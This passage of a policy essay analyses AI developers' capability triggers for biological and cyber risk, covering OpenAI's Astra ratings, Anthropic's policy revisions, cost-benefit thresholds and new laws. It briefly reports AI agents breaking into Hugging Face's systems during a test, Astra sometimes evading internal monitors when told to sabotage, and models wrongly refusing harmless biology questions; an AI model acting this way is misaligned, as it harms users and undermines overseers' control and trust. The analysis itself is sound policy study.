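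Astra exceeded the line on three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". On the tacit knowledge test, it exceeded the line only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. This scoring is reasonable, since a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers it withholds. But it means OpenAI treated missing evidence as a sign of danger both when it scored the tests and when it interpreted the scores. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the line may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models.

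According to both system cards, laboratory studies may eventually change the High rating. The rating, which began as provisional in 2025, was therefore still provisional in September 2026.

OpenAI was much more definite about Astra's ability to attack computer systems. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity because it believed the model met the definition. During one test, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in its attacks. Testers can let a model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether the attack works, but they can't run an equivalent test in biology because the decisive experiment would be a crime.

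OpenAI used four new or retained tests of biological design to assess whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that Astra didn't need Critical safeguards. The thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges that choosing the thresholds was difficult.

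Google DeepMind can prepare and investigate without first deciding whether a model has reached the trigger. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) sets an "alert threshold" for early-warning tests, which flags a model that may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. The company then draws up a response plan, usually centered on protecting the weights and preventing misuse. According to the framework, the company also applies safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of its normal development process.

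Anthropic's wording changed during 2026. The company now calls its trigger for known weapons CB-1 and its trigger for novel weapons CB-2. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic *treats* the model as having CB-1 capabilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons. Anthropic used the same wording for Claude Opus 5 and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as an earlier model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic *judges* that the model has CB-1 capabilities. If the change of verb was deliberate, Anthropic had moved from being unable to rule out that a model had reached the trigger to believing that one had.

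By then, the trigger in doubt was the higher one, CB-2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below it, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### A different condition

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, show that it doesn't, or leave the question open. The simple if-then sentence doesn't specify what to do in the third case. Under the rule-out standard, the developer must put the safeguards in place unless it has shown that the model lacks the capability. Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model for which this standard made a difference.

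The two rules give the same answer when the tests are conclusive. But strong models now pass the easy tests whether or not they could help anyone make a weapon, so almost all of them count as having reached the trigger under the rule-out standard. This may partly explain the High ratings for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. Those models may be able to help novices, or they may only have become so good at exams that OpenAI can no longer rule that out.

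The rule already required no evidence about attackers. Under a rule-out standard, where safeguards apply unless developers can rule out the dangerous capability, it no longer requires substantial evidence about the model either. The argument for safeguards becomes that the model *might* be able to help someone who *might* want to make a weapon. Both parts of this argument rest on possibility, though the capability test was meant to limit that kind of reasoning.

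Developers still have some evidence about a model when tests are inconclusive. In the earlier numerical example, a developer began with a 30 percent estimate that its model was dangerous, and a pass on an easy test raised this to 38 percent. That probability is substantial but far from certainty, yet the rule-out standard requires the same safeguards at 38 percent as at 100 percent. Taken literally, it would require them at 2 percent too, because a developer with a 2 percent doubt hasn't ruled the capability out. Company policies use phrases like "sufficiently far below" without giving a probability.

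### How likely is likely enough?

Whether it makes sense to act on a doubt depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model has really reached the trigger, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would prevent if it has. If the developer acts, it pays C whatever the truth turns out to be. If it doesn't act, it should expect a loss of p × L. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

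p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

The developer doesn't need to believe that the model is dangerous to justify safeguards. A probability above 5 percent is enough if the safeguards cost a twentieth of what they would save, but it has to be above 80 percent if they cost four-fifths.

L is the *expected* loss that the safeguards would prevent, not the damage from a successful attack. It therefore depends on the attempt rate, which the capability trigger left out.

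Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a model that has reached the trigger would add an expected loss of $10 billion a year if it had no safeguards. Classifiers would prevent $8 billion of that loss and cost $200 million a year, including computing, staff time and blocked legitimate work. Holding the model back for a year would prevent all of that loss but cost $8 billion in lost benefits and revenue. The classifiers are worth having if the probability that the model has reached the trigger is above 2.5 percent, and the pause only if it is above 80 percent.

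A developer that puts p at 30 percent should therefore install the classifiers and release the model, because that estimate is high enough to justify the classifiers but much too low to justify a pause. Even the 77 percent estimate that followed a pass on the hard test in the earlier example would fall just short of justifying a pause.

The case for a pause is even weaker once the classifiers are running. They already prevent $8 billion of the expected loss, so a pause would cost $8 billion and prevent only the remaining $2 billion, which no value of p could justify. A pause makes more sense when cheaper safeguards don't work, for instance if somebody has found a reliable jailbreak that the developer can't fix.

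The result also depends heavily on the attempt rate. The pessimist and the skeptic from the earlier example put the expected loss at $1 billion and $10 million a year. With the same safeguards at the same prices, they would need these probabilities:

| Expected yearly loss if the model has reached the trigger | Classifiers are worth it if p is above | A one-year pause is worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|
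| $10 billion | 2.5 percent | 80 percent |
| $1 billion (the pessimist) | 25 percent | Never worth it |
| $10 million (the skeptic) | Never worth it | Never worth it |

If there were a 30 percent chance that the model had reached the trigger, the pessimist would still install the classifiers, though only just. The skeptic wouldn't install them even if the model had certainly reached it. So the rule-out standard is a good rule for cheap safeguards if attempts are frequent enough to matter, but developers can't determine whether they are from how uncertain they are about the model.

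This calculation may help explain why companies respond differently to doubt at different levels. Anthropic treated doubt about whether a model had reached the trigger for known weapons as enough to require safeguards. It was also unsure whether Mythos 5 had reached the trigger for novel weapons, but decided that it hadn't. At OpenAI, a mistaken Critical rating could have far worse consequences than a mistaken High rating, because a Critical rating can halt development.

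A higher standard of proof at the upper triggers makes sense only if the cost of the safeguards rises faster than the losses they prevent. Both the costs and the possible losses are larger at those triggers. If a novel weapon could do ten times as much damage as a known one and the safeguards cost ten times as much, C / L stays the same and the developer should act on the same degree of doubt. Without published estimates of costs and losses, outsiders can't tell whether a higher standard is justified or the developer is just reluctant to declare an expensive trigger reached.

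They may not learn much from the tests either. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the CB-2 judgment depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8.

### The grey zone

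In February 2026, nine months after it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still didn't know whether they had been necessary. The company described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk when it announced a new version of its policy. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial that the company supported hadn't settled the question.

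Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the work on the new policy, calls this the grey zone. He thinks he and others were wrong to imagine a single line that a model would cross. That line had to come early enough for companies to act before they were imposing serious risk on the public, and late enough that crossing it would persuade governments to act. In biology these turned out to be two different points, possibly very far apart. A company reaches the early one when it can no longer show that its model is safe, and the later one when it can convince others that the model is dangerous.

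Anthropic had hoped that its triggers would help close that gap. When a model reached one, the company would introduce safeguards itself and then use the evidence to urge other developers and governments to do the same. But the rule-out standard led it to act before it had such evidence. According to Anthropic, its internal uncertainty produced "a weak external case" for action across the industry. It is hard for a company to argue that everyone else must adopt its safeguards when it has publicly admitted it doesn't know whether they are necessary.

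Cost also helps explain why the same evidence persuaded Anthropic and not governments. Anthropic found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, so a modest probability was enough for it to act. A legislature considering strict limits on a whole industry would impose much larger costs and would reasonably want a higher probability. Legislators may also estimate a lower attempt rate, which raises the required probability further. They can therefore accept everything Anthropic reports about its model and still decline to act.

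Anthropic blames not only weak evidence but also a political climate that had come to favor competitiveness and economic growth over safety, so it is hard to know how much stronger evidence would have achieved. Some other companies did adopt similar classifiers for biological weapons, which is roughly what one would expect if weak evidence is enough to justify cheap safeguards but not expensive ones.

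Inconclusive tests also make provisional safeguards hard to remove. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might lift them from Opus 4 if later tests were reassuring. But laboratory trials are slow, and a reassuring result for an old model would do little to show that its more capable replacement was safe. Safeguards that a company adopts while waiting for better evidence can easily become permanent, so their running costs matter more than those of a temporary measure.

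### What the precautions cost

In 2025, Anthropic described the classifiers' use of computing power as moderate. Karnofsky was more concerned about staff time. Making the models resist jailbreaks required work from teams across the company, and he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate biologists. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 block some help with "dual-use" work, meaning research that could serve either medicine or a weapon. One of OpenAI's examples is troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, which is also an ordinary task in vaccine research. OpenAI deliberately withholds this help from virologists too, because the filter can't reliably tell them from attackers who ask the same question.

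Other refusals are mistakes. OpenAI measures how often its models refuse harmless questions about advanced biology before any outside filter is applied. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30 percent of the test questions, GPT-5.5 refused 8 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused about 1 percent. But Sol was slightly less safe on the most dangerous requests, responding safely to 94.3 percent of them, compared with 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

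When almost everyone asking is harmless, even a 1 percent error rate blocks many legitimate questions. Suppose a system receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from someone trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1 percent of the others would block nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If each wrongly blocked question wasted $10 of a researcher's time, the cost would be about $37 million a year, which is within the $200 million assumed for the classifiers. At $100 each, it would be $365 million. The pessimist would then need a probability of at least 46 percent to justify the classifiers, more than the developer's 30 percent.

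The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the block. Anthropic passes blocked biology questions to a less capable model instead of leaving them unanswered. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions would move a user of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, down to Claude Opus 4.8. That is one user's impression and doesn't show how often it happens. The same post says users can see when they have been moved, so they know the weaker model answered. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 Mythos 5.1 Biology Access* reports that Fable 5.1 falls back to Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8. A better fallback model makes each false alarm less harmful, even if the filter makes just as many mistakes.

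Safeguards added as a precaution can also make the next round of testing harder. GPT-6 Astra refused so many of the tacit knowledge questions that the test couldn't show whether the model was above or below OpenAI's threshold. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without the safety training, as OpenAI did for its Critical-level tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI both exempt vetted researchers from some safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 scheme, an organization needed an existing relationship with the company, proof of legitimacy, basic security and a record of following the rules. Anthropic could then exempt it from particular classifiers while continuing to monitor it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research gives approved organizations more help with dual-use work but still blocks the most dangerous requests. These schemes should remove much of the burden on large institutions.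 They do less for unaffiliated scientists, because OpenAI's biology program accepts only organizations. Individuals can apply to its equivalent program for cybersecurity.

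## Do developers keep commitments that become costly?

A developer can make a well-designed if-then commitment, with safeguards that suit the capability, and still fail to act on it. Whether it adopts the safeguards when the time comes depends largely on what they cost and what happens to companies that break their commitments. Anthropic has the longest record because it adopted the first policy of this kind. It put in place the safeguards it could afford, and in February 2026 it stopped implying that it would pause if it couldn't provide the rest.

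### Safeguards within reach

Anthropic counts its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse among the policy's successes because it developed them to meet its own ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky doubts that the company would have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to have them. Other staff then had to build them into products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from blocked customers and make sure that partners who sell access to Claude ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave them a common reason to cooperate.

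This account comes from the company and from an employee who advised it on the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. OpenAI built similar safeguards under a different framework. That could mean commitments work, or that any large developer would have adopted safeguards this affordable.

The record on security is less clear. Some people at Anthropic thought the ASL-3 standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On May 14, 2025, shortly before the company activated the safeguards, it amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version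 3.4* (2026) justifies the amendment in its change log by arguing that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed its standard just before it had to meet it.

### How a costly response distorts the test

The next biological trigger in the old policy was a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons program. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights from state-backed thieves. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching triggers at this level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security, meant to stop the most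 capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

Declaring that the trigger had been reached would therefore have greatly harmed the company, and Karnofsky thought the public would have gained little. He describes heavy pressure to find that models lacked the capability, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His testimony about the pressure is credible because it embarrasses his employer, but a person under pressure can't easily tell how much it has affected his judgment.

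The earlier cost example helps explain why a pause creates so much more pressure than classifiers do. In that example, if a model had reached the trigger, classifiers costing $200 million a year would prevent $8 billion of expected loss, and a one-year pause costing $8 billion would prevent $10 billion. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the loss from attacks, through lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose also it would pay the whole cost of the classifiers but half the cost of a pause, and people who go without the model would bear the rest.

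| | Cost to the company | Loss the company avoids if the model has reached the trigger | Worth it to the company if the probability is above | Worth it to society if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | $200 million | $800 million | 25 percent | 2.5 percent |
| One-year pause | $4 billion | $1 billion | Never worth it | 80 percent |

A company that puts the probability of an attack at 30 percent has a selfish reason to install the classifiers, but even a company that is certain of an attack has no selfish reason to pause. If it has promised to pause once a model reaches the trigger, the easiest way to avoid pausing without openly breaking the promise is to conclude that the model hasn't reached it.

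This can happen without anyone lying. Staff decide which tests to run, how hard to work at getting the model's best performance, where to set the pass mark and how to interpret a middling score. Each decision can be defensible even if they all favor the same result. The rule-out standard should help, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also decides when it has met that burden.

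Outsiders then learn less from an announcement that a model is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of a developer's models have reached a trigger. With nothing at stake, the developer correctly reports 90 percent of these and wrongly reports 10 percent of the others, so about 5 percent of the models it calls safe have actually reached the trigger. Under pressure not to report, it reports only 40 percent of the models that have reached the trigger and 2 percent of the others, and that 5 percent rises to about 21 percent. But an announcement that a model has reached the trigger becomes more believable. Its chance of being right rises from 79 to 90 percent, because the developer had a reason not to make it.

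A company can also make a commitment less demanding by rewriting its trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the trigger for novel weapons at a model that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In May 2026 the company changed both the level of help and the level of damage. The model must now be able to stand in for a rare specialist, which is a higher bar than "significantly help", but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat that concerns it.

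Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but still fell short of the revised trigger. Under the February wording, that much help would have met at least part of the condition. Without a published comparison of the model against both versions, outsiders can't tell whether the revision affected the result.

### The February 2026 revision

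Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and it took effect a year later. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| If a model can | Anthropic will, on its own | Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
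| Make novel weapons feasible for a well-resourced team | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and monitor its AI development, and publish externally reviewed reports on risk | The same argument even for attackers backed by leading states, and for company insiders and the AI models themselves |

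*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic no longer describes its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Dropping that language also removed the implied promise to pause, but Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

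Anthropic's biological commitments are still if-then commitments, but the "then" is now something the company already does or expects to be able to do. It no longer promises to delay a model on biological grounds, and says only that it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so. In place of the old promise, it publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it grades itself against. Karnofsky thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to keep staff working toward them.

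Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and cautious companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

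For biological weapons, the argument is about marginal risk, since a pause by Anthropic prevents few attacks if a rival already offers the same help without safeguards. The argument is weaker when rivals are further behind. A company nine months ahead could pause for three months, keep the new ability from attackers during that time and still be ahead. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

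If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others and none will stop. Karnofsky doesn't see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would prefer a joint pause but none dares to go first. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever anyone had promised. He also expects a lone pause to look alarmist while the evidence remains ambiguous. If he is right about the rivals, only regulation could make those companies stop.

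The new policy still promises delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. But "highly capable" is defined by the trigger for automated AI research, so neither promise applies to a model that is dangerous only in biology.

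### Escape clauses

The early commitments had exceptions. METR's 2023 proposal suggested that a developer might carry on if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy limited the exception to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a trigger, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

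OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

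These clauses follow from the reasoning about marginal risk. But to use one, a developer has to judge a competitor's model and safeguards, which it knows much less about than its own. It also decides for itself whether it would add only a little to the danger. OpenAI's last condition is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any filter would be more protective than none.

Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the exception later. Williams and Freund think that would have been worse than dropping the promise openly, because the company would have had an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Karnofsky feared that if Anthropic used the exception and nobody was alarmed, other developers would learn that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient.

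In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the new policy goes further than the 2024 exception, which applied when a rival was passing a trigger and Anthropic's own model would add little risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic can reach a trigger before anyone else and continue, even if its model adds a great deal of risk. The collective-action argument doesn't fully answer this objection. It explains why a company shouldn't stop when others have already reached the trigger, but is much less convincing when the company gets there first.

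### The charge of broken promises

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, so in a narrow sense it broke no rule by revising it. Its critics reply that its staff had described the policy as a firmer commitment. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who once told a skeptic in writing that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees told him that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Hubinger later defended his statement by saying he had meant that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

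Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he objects that people relied on the promise, for instance when deciding whether to work at the company or criticize it, and he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking its word even when that is the best option left. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged the political environment of 2026, but argued that the new commitments still have some force because they involve more transparency and outside scrutiny.

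Williams and Freund first viewed the revision negatively but became more positive. They worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since a published report that admits to high risk will never cause as much stir as a broken pause pledge. They also worry that other companies may weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. Their verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

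That reasoning is sound if the old promise had no effect on behavior, but a promise can matter even if the company would probably break it. If there was a one-in-five chance that Anthropic would have honored it, the threat of a pause would still have given staff some reason to finish safeguards early, and a violation would have been obvious to everyone. Anthropic has to weigh these benefits against the pressure on its risk assessments that Karnofsky describes, and nobody has measured either.

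The dispute grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the dropped pause commitments. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they probably signed for different reasons, so the count is weak evidence of whether the new policy is worse than the old one. The episode does show that going back on a voluntary commitment can damage a company's reputation, which is also the main penalty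 for missing the new goals.

### Two high triggers that companies declared

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached a high trigger outside biology. These cases are some evidence of what companies do when a declaration has consequences.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The company's own framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical definition, and two days later the company released it with limits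 on its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it covered. The capability trigger wasn't the only cause of the delay. OpenAI began the two-week pause after a separate incident in which its AI agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

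OpenAI had promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it paused some work, continued the work that met the new requirements, and then decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough for release. The safeguards did improve, with Astra refusing 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

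The Astra case shows that a company will declare that a high trigger has been met when it has working attacks as evidence and can build the safeguards in weeks. Neither condition holds for the upper biological triggers. The rating may also have helped OpenAI commercially, because a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable to people who defend computer systems. A model rated Critical in biology has no comparable market.

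On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its trigger for automated AI research, which was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that trigger and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic no longer had to rule out the entry-level capability, but it didn't abandon the subject, because it had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

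The company then revised the higher trigger in April and again in July. In the July version, a model can reach it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also declare the trigger met if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the normal rate, with AI plausibly accounting for much of the increase. That rate means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better methods together normally multiply effective scale by 9 in a year, they would multiply it by about 81.

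In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic declared the trigger met in its *S-1/A-2*, an amended filing for its share sale. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

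This declaration was precautionary and did not trigger an automatic pause. The July policy requires Anthropic to pursue its security and monitoring projects, and to obtain an outside review if it removes important evidence from a public report covering a highly capable model. The review requirement could matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outside reviewers can see more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a nonpublic document and on passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report. But the declaration rests on future models, so it isn't obvious that any current model counts as highly capable. The two remaining promises to delay also depend on a model being highly capable.

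The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when candor is less likely to hurt it. But it is weak evidence for the prediction, because Anthropic also had a reason to want the trigger met: faster progress is good news to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as telling investors in the October version of the filing that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, that it will lose to its rivals if it fails, and that it won't slow frontier AI development on its own. Neither company has yet had to decide whether to declare a trigger met when doing so would mean pausing for many months.

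### What the law enforces

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

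Neither law sets a biological trigger, lists the safeguards that must follow or requires a pause. The developer chooses its own triggers and responses and may change both, provided it does so publicly. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the $4 billion that a pause cost the company in the example above. These laws can expose a developer that quietly ignores its framework, but they do little to stop one from openly weakening it. They may even encourage developers to promise less so that they have less to violate.

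Whether a commitment is legally binding depends largely on which document the law covers. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to meet its legal duties, so breaking a promise in the policy doesn't necessarily violate the framework. OpenAI also put its High and Critical biological triggers into its compliance framework, so it has less room to treat them as purely voluntary.

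The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an if-then rule. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks, which include chemical and biological ones, are acceptable. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not.

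The penalties under the Act are much larger. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that the European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is large enough to affect a decision about a short delay. But to use these powers against a developer that wrongly called a model safe, the Commission would have to show that the biological risk was unacceptable, using the same kinds of tests that left the developers unsure.

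## How can a capability trigger be combined with estimates of probability?

A capability trigger is easy to apply but leaves out how often anyone would attempt an attack. Risk estimates include that rate, but they are usually too uncertain to settle a release decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using the two at different stages. A developer would first set a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills a given number of people. It would then model how an AI model's capabilities could lead to that harm, find the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without safeguards, and make that capability the trigger. From then on, it would rely mainly on the trigger to decide whether to release a model. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk goals to decide which safety measures to require of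 power plants.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues thought AI companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely the harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a trigger too strict, for example if attackers can't get access to the model or society strengthens its defenses. Risk modeling was still not universal at the end of 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 2 percent for it because the developer's framework defined no method.

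### Setting a limit on risk

The main attraction of a risk threshold is that it limits the harm itself, whereas a capability is only a proxy for harm. The same limit, in expected deaths or dollars, can apply to both biology and cyberattacks, so a company is less likely to spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a large one. Risk estimates alone could provide that benefit, as Koessler and colleagues concede, but a limit also obliges the company to act on its estimates and makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk they show is acceptable. Because a limit doesn't prescribe safeguards, it also leaves developers free to find better or cheaper ones.

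The biggest objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Past incidents are few, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) add that noisy biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to measure what AI contributes, or even to set a credible baseline.

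A limit may also just shift the pressure on a company's judgment from deciding how much risk is acceptable to estimating the risk. The company can still produce a low estimate, and a risk estimate leaves more room for this than a test score does. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody controls the total. They also think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits.

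Risk limits copied from other industries would work badly for AI, although regulators have often borrowed limits this way. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept yearly chances ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. By one estimate, a capable AI model without safeguards might add close to one in 100 to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Even safeguards that removed 99.9 percent of that added risk would leave it at about nine times the loosest of these limits. The comparison is rough, because a limit for one kind of transport or installation covers much less activity than the worldwide use of a model. But nobody could check an estimate of AI risk down to one in a million, so a usable limit would have to come from weighing the costs and benefits of AI itself.

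For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. They also describe a scheme with two limits, which many industries use. Above the upper limit, the activity is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the burden of the next measure would far outweigh its benefit. This scheme would suit biological safeguards, whose burdens range from adding a filter to a year's delay.

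*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* sorts biological AI systems into tiers by capability, accessibility and consequence together, without using numbers. The tiers are a rough guide for governance. They can separate a model that anyone can download from an equally capable one with restricted access, but they don't include an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

### Forecasts that assume a capability

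A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another has happened. Forecasters can use it to state in advance how much higher they would consider the risk if a model passed a particular test.

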